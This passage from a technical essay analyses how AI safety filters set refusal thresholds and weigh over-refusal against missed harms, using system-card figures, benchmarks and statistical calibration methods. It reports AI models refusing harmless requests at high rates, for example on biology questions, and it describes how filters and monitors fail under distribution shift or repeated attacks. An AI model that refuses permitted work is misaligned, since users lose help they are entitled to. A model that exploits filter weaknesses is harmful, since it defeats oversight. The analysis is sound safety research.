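harmless refusals per harmful request = share of harmless requests refused × (1 − *b*) ÷ *b*

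where *b* is the share of requests that are harmful. If the filter refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, the ratio falls to 5, but it rises to 500 if only one request in a million is harmful.

The true value of *b* is uncertain, but the refusal rate puts an upper limit on it. If a filter refuses 0.05% of all queries and catches nearly every harmful one, at most about one query in 2,000 can be harmful.

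If the filter with 50 harmless refusals catches 95% of harmful requests, only about 1.9% of the requests it refuses are harmful. With accurate probabilities and a threshold of T = 0.05, that share would be above 5%, because every request the filter refused would have more than a 5% chance of being harmful. So T must be below 2%, or the scores are too high, or the filter acts on an upper probability well above the average. Refusal counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so they are poor evidence about credal width.

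Rates per query also don't show how refusals affect individual users. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries has a 39% chance of at least one refusal if refusals are independent. They probably aren't, since a toxicologist will trigger a weapons filter far more often than someone asking for recipes. A few users may therefore get most of the refusals, but Cunningham and colleagues give no rate per user.

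### One model with and without safety instructions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often several models refuse harmless requests and miss harmful ones, with and without a system prompt (instructions a developer places before a conversation). Anthropic wrote the test sets, which cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The harmless requests concern sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer. The test leaves out the separate classifiers used in production, so the model itself acts as the filter. A harmful request counts as missed in this table if the response helped with the harm.

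| Model | Harmful requests missed, without → with prompt | Harmless requests refused, without → with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% → 0.47% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% → 0.46% | 0.01% → 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% → 1.46% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% → 0.80% | 0.59% → 1.54% |

For every model, the prompt reduces misses and increases refusals. For Fable 5.1, misses fall by 4.86 percentage points and refusals rise by 0.34 points. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and these rates held in ordinary use, the prompt would cause about 700 extra refusals for each extra harm it prevented. The real number is probably lower because most ordinary requests are less sensitive than those in the test. Anthropic also grades strictly, counting some responses as harmful because of their procedural detail even when they discouraged the activity.

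These rates are per request, and rates per conversation can be much worse. On single requests about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 without the prompt responded safely 99.3% of the time. In longer conversations with a simulated user, it responded appropriately throughout in only 60% of them, or 94% with the prompt. The conversations must be harder or graded more strictly, because failures at the single-request rate of 0.7% would take about 73 turns to bring the figure down to 60%. The per-conversation figure is more relevant to a filter like the one on the mental-health chatbot, but the 60% has a margin of error of 14 points either way.

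### A deliberately cautious filter

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the model's safety classifiers to be cautious and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure covers cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Because it counts sessions, it can't be compared directly with the weapons filter's 0.05% per query. If a session contained 20 independent requests, for example, 5% per session would mean about 0.26% per request. A block disrupts users' work less than an ordinary refusal, because a less capable model answers instead.

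Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the cybersecurity classifiers block. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that the classifiers would miss fewer harmful requests. According to a later Anthropic post, scanning publicly accessible computer systems belongs to a low-risk category that the classifiers often block, while debugging and log analysis should normally pass.

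The safety margin is more like lowering the refusal threshold T than widening the credal set, the set of hypotheses the filter takes seriously. Anthropic's diagrams place requests on a single scale from harmless to harmful and show the margin as a shift in the refusal boundary along that scale. Widening the credal set would add refusals only for requests on which the hypotheses disagree.

In June, after Amazon researchers found that Fable 5 could be made to identify some software vulnerabilities, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the new classifier also flags routine coding and debugging more often, but did not say how much more often.

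In August, Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology filter, which had blocked almost all biology queries at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but did not publish a miss rate from before or after the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately and how much came from accepting more risk.

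The September system card comes closer to reporting both refusals and misses for cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's and reached the maximum score on Anthropic's test of harmful requests. But a filter that catches everything in a test may still miss harder cases, so a perfect score gives little indication of how close the threshold is to letting harm through.

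### Why benchmarks disagree

Outside tests of Fable 5 found far higher refusal rates than the launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators found that the model refused about 35% of the long tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These rates are compatible with the launch figure because few ordinary sessions involve such subjects.

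Even within one subject, the difficulty of harmless questions affects how often a filter flags them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's weapons filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless questions while blocking attacks equally well, so some of the over-refusal came from a limited ability to tell harmless questions from harmful ones.

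*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found a similar effect when it scored guardrails by the share of harmful prompts they blocked minus the share of harmless prompts they blocked. One text classifier scored 87 points with ordinary harmless prompts but only 22 with harmless prompts chosen to be difficult. Another fell only from 80 to 71. The paper's main concern is that evaluations may also credit a guardrail with refusals the underlying model would have made without it.

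Older over-refusal benchmarks may now be too easy to reveal such differences. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and found that they refused almost none of the harmless prompts in the classic suites. Specialised tests can give very different results. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of harmless prompts about biological research. That figure comes from only 12 prompts, which were chosen for the study and tried five times each, so it may not hold for biology requests in general. Framing also mattered, as Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of all the prompts in the baseline version and 87% under one alternative framing.

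A refusal rate on harmless requests is most useful alongside the rate on harmful ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) gives both for models asked to screen biological sequences:

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |

Sonnet 5 refused slightly more toxins than Opus 4.8 but nearly six times as many harmless sequences. A model could also examine a toxin's sequence and flag it as hazardous without refusing, so not every toxin it failed to refuse was a miss.

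Results also depend on whether sending a case to a human counts as blocking it. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a filter that looks for hidden instructions in the material AI agents read. The filter sent 68.5% of all traffic to a reviewer. When those referrals counted as blocks, it caught 94.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 11.7% of harmless records. When only outright blocks counted, the same run caught 0.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless records.

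### Designs that would use a set

Eslamimehr's SAGE, a design from July 2026, starts with a probability distribution over five conditions, from benign to imminent severe harm. It surrounds this distribution with an epsilon-contamination set and gives each possible response a risk score:

risk = (1 − ε) × average loss + ε × worst loss

Here ε is an allowance for differences between live traffic and the calibration data. The filter permits only responses whose risk is at or below a ceiling, then chooses among them by weighing their downsides, including the denial of harmless requests. If no response qualifies, it chooses the one with the lowest risk.

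This is the same as contaminating a harm estimate, except that besides allowing or refusing, SAGE can give a limited answer, refuse and suggest an alternative, or send the case for review. Suppose the ceiling is 0.05, and a full answer has an average loss of 0.01 and a worst loss of 1. A limited answer has an average loss of 0.002 and a worst loss of 0.2. At ε = 0.1, the full answer's risk is 0.109 and the limited answer's is 0.022, so the user still gets a limited answer. The limited answer exceeds the ceiling only when ε is above about 0.24. Widening the set would therefore deny users less help if the system had useful intermediate responses.

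Another rule in SAGE could undo this advantage. The filter sends a case for review, or refuses if review is unavailable, whenever the two least risky responses differ in risk by less than a set minimum. Refusal and review would both normally carry very little risk, so the difference between them could be tiny even for a harmless request. Unless the designer set the minimum extremely low, the filter might withhold nearly everything.

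SAGE also acts on the highest risk estimate from several detectors. Eslamimehr proves that if each detector misses at most a certain share of harmful cases and their misses are independent, the chance that all of them miss is at most the product of those shares. If a shared weakness can make them all fail together, the probability of that failure is added to the product. For example, three detectors that each miss 10% of harmful cases would together miss 0.1%, or about 2.1% if they also have a 2% chance of failing together.

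Eslamimehr gives no matching bound for false alarms. If each detector independently flags 0.5% of harmless requests, the three together refuse about 1.5% of them. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the three detectors refuse about 149 harmless requests for each harmful one received, compared with 50 for a single detector. After accounting for the shared weakness, we would expect the two extra detectors to refuse about 1,250 more harmless requests for each additional harmful request they caught.

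The experiment in Eslamimehr's paper sent 84 prompts to each of ten existing models without the SAGE gate in front of them, so it does not test any of this. The eight models with usable results in every risk area refused none of the harmless requests that automated judges scored. However, each model received only 18 clearly harmless prompts, and even zero refusals in 18 would be compatible with a true refusal rate of 15%. Opus 4.7, which refused 92% of the harmless prompts in *RefusalBench*, also refused none of those scored here.

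*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) builds a credal set from several small modifications of one language model. The system, which is not a harm filter, commits to an answer only if no distribution in the set favours another. This rule needs no threshold, but with only two answers, "harmful" and "harmless", it would declare an action harmless whenever the upper probability of harm was below 0.5. A harm filter would still need a threshold T well below 0.5.

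Anthropic's weapons filter has a probe and a classifier that could serve as a set of hypotheses, but it averages their scores. If the probe's score corresponds to a 90% probability of harm and the classifier's to 1%, the combined score corresponds to about 30%, while a filter that used the higher score would act on 90%. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either alone, and that the two ranked cases less similarly than a pair of classifiers did. They report results for weighted averages, but not for a rule that takes the higher score.

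Their traffic figures give a rough idea of how much that rule might raise the refusal rate. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, but the filter refuses only 0.05%. If the probe could refuse on its own at its current threshold, the refusal rate would be about 110 times as high. This overstates the likely increase, because the designers set the probe's threshold low, assuming that a false alarm would only trigger another check. It would be fairer to choose new thresholds for the two rules and compare the rules on the same stored scores.

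## Choosing and defending a width

No published record shows which credal width works well in practice, so a designer has to justify one on other grounds. These could be how likely the width is to exclude the true hypothesis, what mistakes the filter makes on labelled examples, and how serious those mistakes are.

### Fixing the chance of losing the truth

With a posterior cutoff, the designer can choose a failure probability δ and set α just below δ × *w*, where *w* is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The coverage proof then limits the chance of ever dropping the true hypothesis to δ. But nobody knows *w*. Cohen and colleagues suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude below *w*, but say they have no general guidance on estimating *w* because it depends entirely on the prior. If the prior favours short programs, even the choice of programming language matters, and they see no clear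 criteria for choosing one.

Suppose a designer guesses that the true hypothesis takes 20 bits to write down, and wants δ = 0.01. If the prior halves with every extra bit, *w* is about one in a million and α must be below about 9.5 × 10⁻⁹. Now suppose the guess is too low by seven bits, which is less than one character of ordinary text. The true hypothesis then takes 27 bits, and the upper bound on the chance of losing it rises to 128%, which guarantees nothing.

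The designer can avoid guessing by calculating which hypotheses the guarantee covers. For a given α and δ, it covers every hypothesis with a prior above α ÷ δ. With α = 10⁻⁵ and δ = 0.01, that threshold is 0.001, and critics can check whether the dangers they worry about have priors above it.

### A contamination level with a guarantee

Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, calibrates ε without any guess about the truth's prior. He requires that, whichever hypothesis is true, the chance of getting data that give it an upper posterior probability of γ or less is at most γ. This only has to hold for values of γ up to about 0.1, because only low values count as evidence against a hypothesis. An ε of at least 1 ÷ (2 − 0.1), or 10/19, is enough:

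1. Put all the contamination on the true hypothesis. If its likelihood is *L* and the average likelihood under the reference prior is *m*, its upper posterior probability is at least ε*L* ÷ [(1 − ε)*m* + ε*L*].
2. With ε = 10/19, this can be γ or less only if *L* ÷ *m* is at most 0.9 × γ ÷ (1 − γ). For γ up to 0.1, that is no more than γ.
3. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that *L* ÷ *m* is γ or less is at most γ. The filter that compares each likelihood with the average relies on the same fact.

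The result holds for any reference prior and any hypotheses. If there are only a few hypotheses and the reference prior weights them equally, a smaller ε is enough, about 0.05 for two hypotheses and 0.37 for four. All these values assume that the filter contaminates the prior. A filter that contaminated its final harm estimate by the same amounts would refuse every action at T = 0.05.

Walley's guarantee is about hypotheses, so it doesn't directly limit missed harms. With the original priors of the four-hypothesis example and ε = 10/19, U(B) is 0.035. The filter would allow B, although B carries a 20% risk if hypothesis 3 is true. To get a guarantee about harm, the designer can admit every hypothesis with an upper probability above 0.05 and use the highest harm probability among them. Hypotheses 3 and 4 have upper probabilities of 0.17 and 0.46, so both enter the set and the filter refuses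 B and C.

The main objection is that the method is extremely cautious. In one of Walley's examples, six draws from a bag of marbles produce one red marble. With a uniform prior, the probability that at least half the marbles are red is 1/16, but Walley's upper probability is 0.46. It falls to 0.04 only if there is just one red in twelve draws. His 95% intervals for the mean of a normal distribution are at least 1.25 times as wide as the standard ones, partly because they remain valid under any rule for when to stop collecting data. A filter that checks after every observation needs that protection. But Walley accepts that the method has low power, and for practical problems he prefers weaker guarantees that allow sharper conclusions.

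A single posterior would be less cautious, but it can give harm a low probability just because the data are imprecise. Martin discusses a 2019 theorem by Balch and colleagues which shows that, without real prior information, any method that produces a single posterior will often give high probability to some false hypotheses. Suppose a machine does harm if somebody is within a metre of a certain point, and a sensor measures people's positions along a line with a standard error of 20 metres. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that a person is in the danger zone never exceeds 4%, and a less precise sensor would lower that maximum. An averaging filter with T = 0.05 therefore always lets the machine run, even when somebody is standing at the point. The 4% would be a fair estimate if people were equally likely to be anywhere, but here the designer chose the flat prior only for lack of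 information.

### Admitting models that the data cannot rule out

Economists have a different way to set the size of a neighbourhood. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) argue that investors who distrust their model of the economy should guard against models that the available data could not reliably distinguish from it.

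The detection error measures this. If a statistician gives two models equal prior probability and picks the one with the higher likelihood, the detection error is the chance of picking the wrong model, averaged over the case where the first is true and the case where the second is. It is 50% if the data cannot separate the models and close to zero if the data would clearly identify the true one.

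For two normal models with the same variance, the calculation is short. Let *d* again be the average difference in log-likelihood per observation. After *n* independent observations, the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true model has a normal distribution with mean *nd* and variance 2*nd*. The statistician errs when it is negative, so

detection error = Φ(−√(*nd*/2))

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. A designer who chooses a detection error can solve for the largest *d* to admit:

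| Detection error | Largest *d* with 100 observations | Largest *d* with 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.014 | 0.0014 |
| 10% | 0.033 | 0.0033 |
| 5% | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| 1% | 0.108 | 0.0108 |

A lower detection error gives a wider set, because the filter then also admits models that could usually be detected from the data. Bonhomme and Weidner (2018), in *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification*, use the same approach for economic models in general and mention 1% and 5% as possible levels. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015) uses 20%, following earlier work. These precedents imply values of *d* that differ by a factor of nearly eight. Bonhomme and Weidner recommend reporting results for several levels, and a filter's designer could likewise publish the refusal rate at each one.

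Suppose the reference model gives one kind of chatbot reply a 2% chance of harm, and the designer has 100 recorded outcomes. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives a detection error of 10% for a model with a harm rate of about 7%. The upper probability is then 0.07, so the filter refuses at T = 0.05. With about 230 outcomes, the upper probability falls to 0.05 and the filter can start to allow such replies.

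For complicated models the exact error is hard to compute, so Anderson and colleagues use an upper bound. For the normal models this bound is ½ × *e*^(−*nd*/4), which gives 22% when the true error is 10%. A designer who set the bound to 10% would admit values of *d* up to 0.064 and get a set about twice as wide as intended.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical test is too simple in some ways. It compares only two models, treats them as equally likely beforehand, counts both kinds of error as equally bad, and requires a choice after a fixed amount of data. Few of these conditions suit a harm filter, where missing a harm is usually much worse than refusing a harmless request.

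A more basic objection is that the set surrounds a single reference model. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), a review of monetary economics, cites a 2003 warning by Levin and Williams that this kind of robustness may be "somewhat illusory", because policymakers are far more uncertain about the right model than such a set allows. If the designers of the mental-health chatbot start from a badly mistaken account of psychosis, a small set around it may leave out the correct one.

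The set can also be too wide, because a model that differs from the reference model only in its predictions about an unobserved harm has a detection error of 50% and is always included. The designer has to decide beforehand which parts of the reference model might be wrong. Bonhomme and Weidner do this by allowing errors only in specific parts of a model, such as the assumed distribution of differences between individuals.

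### Calibrating on labelled harms

A designer who has examples of actions known to be harmful can use the filter's performance on them to choose the width. This approach doesn't require the true hypothesis to be on the list. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a method for limiting the expected value of any loss that never rises as a set grows. Missed harms meet this condition.

For a posterior cutoff, the method works as follows:

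1. For each of *n* harmful examples, find the largest α at which the filter refuses it. In the four-hypothesis example, this is about 0.028 for action B and 0.0074 for action C.
2. For each possible α, count the examples that the filter would miss.
3. Choose the largest α, and so the narrowest set, for which (misses + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) is no higher than the target miss rate.

The added 1 is necessary because a miss rate measured on a sample varies by chance and may be below the target when the true rate is above it, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Suppose the set is just wide enough to catch all *n* examples. The filter then misses a new harmful case only if that case needs a wider set than any of the examples did. If all *n* + 1 cases come from the same source, each is equally likely to be the one that needs the widest set, so the chance of a miss is at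 most 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). With B and C as the only examples, the filter could guarantee only a miss rate of at most one in three. To guarantee at most one in 1,000 with no misses among the examples, it would need 999 of them.

This guarantee is an average over all the samples the designer might have collected. After 999 examples without a miss, there may be a 37% chance that the filter's true miss rate is above one in 1,000. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares the average guarantee with one that holds with high probability for the threshold actually chosen. The stronger guarantee leads to a more cautious threshold and usually needs more data, but the paper suggests it may be preferable if a single violation would be very harmful.

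| Target miss rate | Harmful examples needed on average | Harmful examples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | about 3 million |

These numbers assume that the filter catches every example. If it misses one, the requirements for a target of one in 1,000 rise to 1,999 and about 4,700 examples.

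Collecting that many harmful examples can be very expensive. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, finding 999 in ordinary traffic means labelling about ten million requests. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate mobile phones, avoids this by setting its target for harmful actions as a share of all actions. A filter can meet such a target while missing most rare harms.

An overall miss rate can also hide a failure on one type of harm. A filter that misses one harm in 1,000 might be missing every case of a type that makes up a thousandth of all harms. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses a similar problem in AI agents' requests to software tools. It sets a separate limit for each type of field in a request and pools high-risk types that have too few examples. Setting separate limits of one miss in 1,000 for ten types of harm would require nearly 10,000 harmful examples.

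The method controls one type of error, and the other then depends on how well the filter separates harmful cases from harmless ones. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) caps the rate of missed attacks, then searches for the instructions that let a language-model judge pass the most harmless requests. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) limits false alarms instead. With Claude Sonnet 4 as a detector of phishing emails, its method cut false alarms from 4.0% to 0.8% of legitimate emails, but the share of phishing emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. If 2% of emails were phishing, this would mean about 314 fewer false alarms and 13 more misses per 10,000 emails. Calibration cannot determine whether avoiding about 25 false alarms is worth one more miss, because that depends on how much harm each error does.

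All these guarantees assume exchangeability, roughly that new cases come from the same source as the examples. If 1% of future harmful requests are of a new kind that the filter always misses, the miss rate is at least 1%, ten times a target of 0.1%. Designers who write their own harmful examples because real ones are scarce can't be sure the assumption holds even at launch.

Attackers break it deliberately. If each attempt independently has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 63%, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better. Bengio and colleagues also worry that the AI agent itself might learn to find loopholes in the filter's risk estimates. *Conformal Risk Control* includes extensions for changing data and adversarial risk, but they require the designer to specify how the data will change or what the adversary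 can do.

Designers have no examples of a catastrophe that has never happened, so they can't calibrate a filter on it. A filter could catch every known type of harmful request and still have no hypothesis under which a new kind of action is dangerous. Labelled data are therefore good evidence about how wide the set should be for common, stable harms, but provide little evidence about unprecedented ones.

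### Costs and stakes

If the harm probability *p* is reliable, the costs of the two errors determine the threshold. Let *c* be the cost of refusing a harmless action and *m* the cost of allowing a harmful one. Allowing the action has an expected cost of *p* × *m*, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*. Refusing is cheaper when

*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *m*)

so the right-hand side is T. A threshold of 0.05 implies that a missed harm is 19 times as costly as an over-refusal. If the harm becomes ten times worse, the ratio is 190 and T falls to about 0.005.

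Another view is that higher stakes call for a wider set. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's reliability threshold works this way, and Hill's approach also ties the set to the stakes. The more important a decision is, the more confident people should be in a belief before they rely on it. Fewer beliefs meet that standard, so more probability distributions remain in the set.

Widening the set can't replace a threshold that reflects the cost ratio. Suppose the harm in the four-hypothesis example becomes ten times worse. An averaging filter that follows the cost ratio lowers T to 0.005, while a filter that uses the highest figure in its set can keep T at 0.05 and widen the set by lowering α from 0.05 to 0.005. Both refuse B and C, but only the averaging filter also refuses an action with a 1% risk under every hypothesis. At a cost ratio of 190, that refusal is correct, because allowing the action is on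 average as bad as 1.9 over-refusals, and refusing it is about as bad as one.

Bayesians object to any widening of the set, because hypothesis 4 doesn't become more credible when more people would be hurt if it were true. On this view, the stakes belong in the utilities, the numerical values the decision-maker gives to outcomes, and utilities already lower T when the harm is worse. Widening the set as well counts the stakes twice. If the filter in the example did both, it would also refuse action A, because U(A) is 0.01 with all four hypotheses. The average risk of A is only 0.0014, so allowing it is, in expectation, about a quarter as bad as an over-refusal.

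The reply is that a wider set can reflect the decision-maker's lower willingness to rely on the weights, rather than a change of belief. A rough guess about the prior may be good enough for choosing the wording of an email but not for deciding whether to release instructions for making a dangerous virus, even though the evidence for the guess is the same. A Bayesian can answer by putting a probability distribution over the possible priors, but averaging over it produces a single prior again, and somebody has to justify the new distribution.

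The reply is convincing where the weights are poorly founded, as they usually are for rare catastrophes, but much weaker where long experience supports them. The designer could accommodate both views by letting the stakes determine δ. If dropping the true hypothesis could do ten times as much damage, the designer can require the chance of dropping it to be a tenth as large, which makes α ten times lower. Similarly, a factory might inspect a more dangerous product more strictly without believing that its machines had become less reliable. The filter would still refuse A, but the designer could explain that this refusal is needed for protection in case hypothesis 4 is true.

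Löhr and colleagues also keep the two choices apart. Their method has one setting, a likelihood cutoff, for how badly a distribution may fit the data and another for how much weight to give the worst losses. But as the cutoff approaches zero, the set comes to include every distribution and the second setting stops making a difference. A designer who makes the set wide enough therefore loses control over how the filter balances average and extreme losses.

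### Reducing refusals without a looser guarantee

Raising α can make a filter refuse less often, but it weakens the protection against dropping the true hypothesis. New evidence can remove hypotheses while α stays the same. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour.

In the four-hypothesis example, α = 0.0004 is low enough to protect every hypothesis at δ = 0.05, so the filter refuses B and C. Suppose the mentor performs action C and no harm follows. Hypothesis 4 gave this outcome a probability of 0.40 and hypothesis 1 gave it 0.999, so hypothesis 4 loses more than half its weight relative to hypothesis 1. After four harmless demonstrations, hypothesis 4 drops out of the set and the filter allows C. Allowing B takes 20 harmless demonstrations, because hypothesis 3 gives B only a 20% chance of harm.

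Demonstrating an action is dangerous if the alarming hypothesis is true. Under hypothesis 4, four demonstrations of C have a 97% chance of causing harm at least once. The mentor therefore needs independent reasons to think the action is safe, or a setting, such as a simulation, where a mistake does no damage. Demonstrating other actions helps only if the hypotheses connect those actions to the one in question.

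The filter can also ask a human about individual cases. A simple rule is to ask when the harm probability is above T under some hypotheses in the set and below T under others. With all four hypotheses in the set, the filter sends B and C to a reviewer and allows A. It refuses any action whose harm probability is above T under every hypothesis. If the harm probability is reliable, the filter can instead decide when to ask by comparing expected losses. Suppose the loss is 1 for an over-refusal, 19 for a missed harm and 0.2 for a perfectly accurate review. Asking then has the lowest expected loss whenever the harm probability is between about 1% and 80%.

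Human review is hard to scale. If a service receives a million requests a day and refers 1% of them, reviewers who spend two minutes on each need 333 hours a day, or about 42 full-time shifts. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) reduces the work for each case by giving a human or a more cautious model a short list of candidate actions to choose from. Cohen and colleagues describe another approach, by Hoque and colleagues, for systems that imitate a human. The system starts querying the human when its estimated error rises above one threshold and stops when the estimate falls below a lower one. It makes more queries in total but interrupts the human less often.

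Research that targets the points on which hypotheses disagree can be more efficient than waiting for evidence. Suppose each ordinary conversation provides only 0.001 nats of evidence for the truth over a false alarm. With a likelihood-ratio cutoff of 0.01, the filter needs about 4,600 conversations to drop the false alarm. A supervised trial that provides 0.5 nats per case would need about nine cases.

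The filter's own decision rule may give no reason to run such a trial. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, measures how much a decision-maker gains from learning something before choosing, and shows that the answer depends on the rule for handling a credal set. Suppose action C has a benefit of 1 if the release is harmless, a loss of 19 if it is harmful, and a value of 0 if the filter refuses. A worst-case rule over all four hypotheses refuses C, which guarantees 0. If the filter could first learn which hypothesis was true, the worst case would be learning that it was hypothesis 4 and refusing anyway, which is also worth 0, so the information has no value under this rule. Under the posterior weights, however, a filter that now refuses C would gain about 0.95 on average from the information, because it would usually learn that C is acceptable.

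Iskandar recommends reporting both the value under the chosen rule and the range of ordinary values across the set. For a harm filter, this would show when a worst-case rule was obscuring the value of a useful experiment. Information can also widen a credal set, so the designer should check beforehand that the possible results would separate the hypotheses.

### When refusing does harm

These methods mostly treat a refusal as a lost benefit, but refusing a distressed user of a mental-health chatbot may itself cause harm. Counting that harm raises the threshold T. If a wrongful refusal is half as bad as a harmful reply, T is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third, and a threshold of 0.05 would cause far too many refusals.

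A wider set may not help either, because it can include hypotheses under which silence is dangerous. The proof that widening never increases missed harms counts only harms from actions the filter allows, so it overlooks any damage from the additional refusals. Suppose two hypotheses disagree about a user, and the system could also offer to connect them with a trained counsellor:

| Response | Harm under the first hypothesis | Harm under the second hypothesis |
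|---|---|---|
| Send the sympathetic reply | 10% | 1% |
| Stay silent | 1% | 10% |
| Offer a counsellor | 2% | 2% |

At T = 0.05, the filter blocks the reply and the user gets silence, which has the same upper probability of harm as the reply. A filter that also applied the threshold to silence would reject both. The offer of a counsellor passes, and its harm probability is never more than one percentage point above that of the best response. If no such alternative exists, the designer has to compare the harm of replying with the harm of staying silent under each hypothesis. Widening the set cannot make either one safe.
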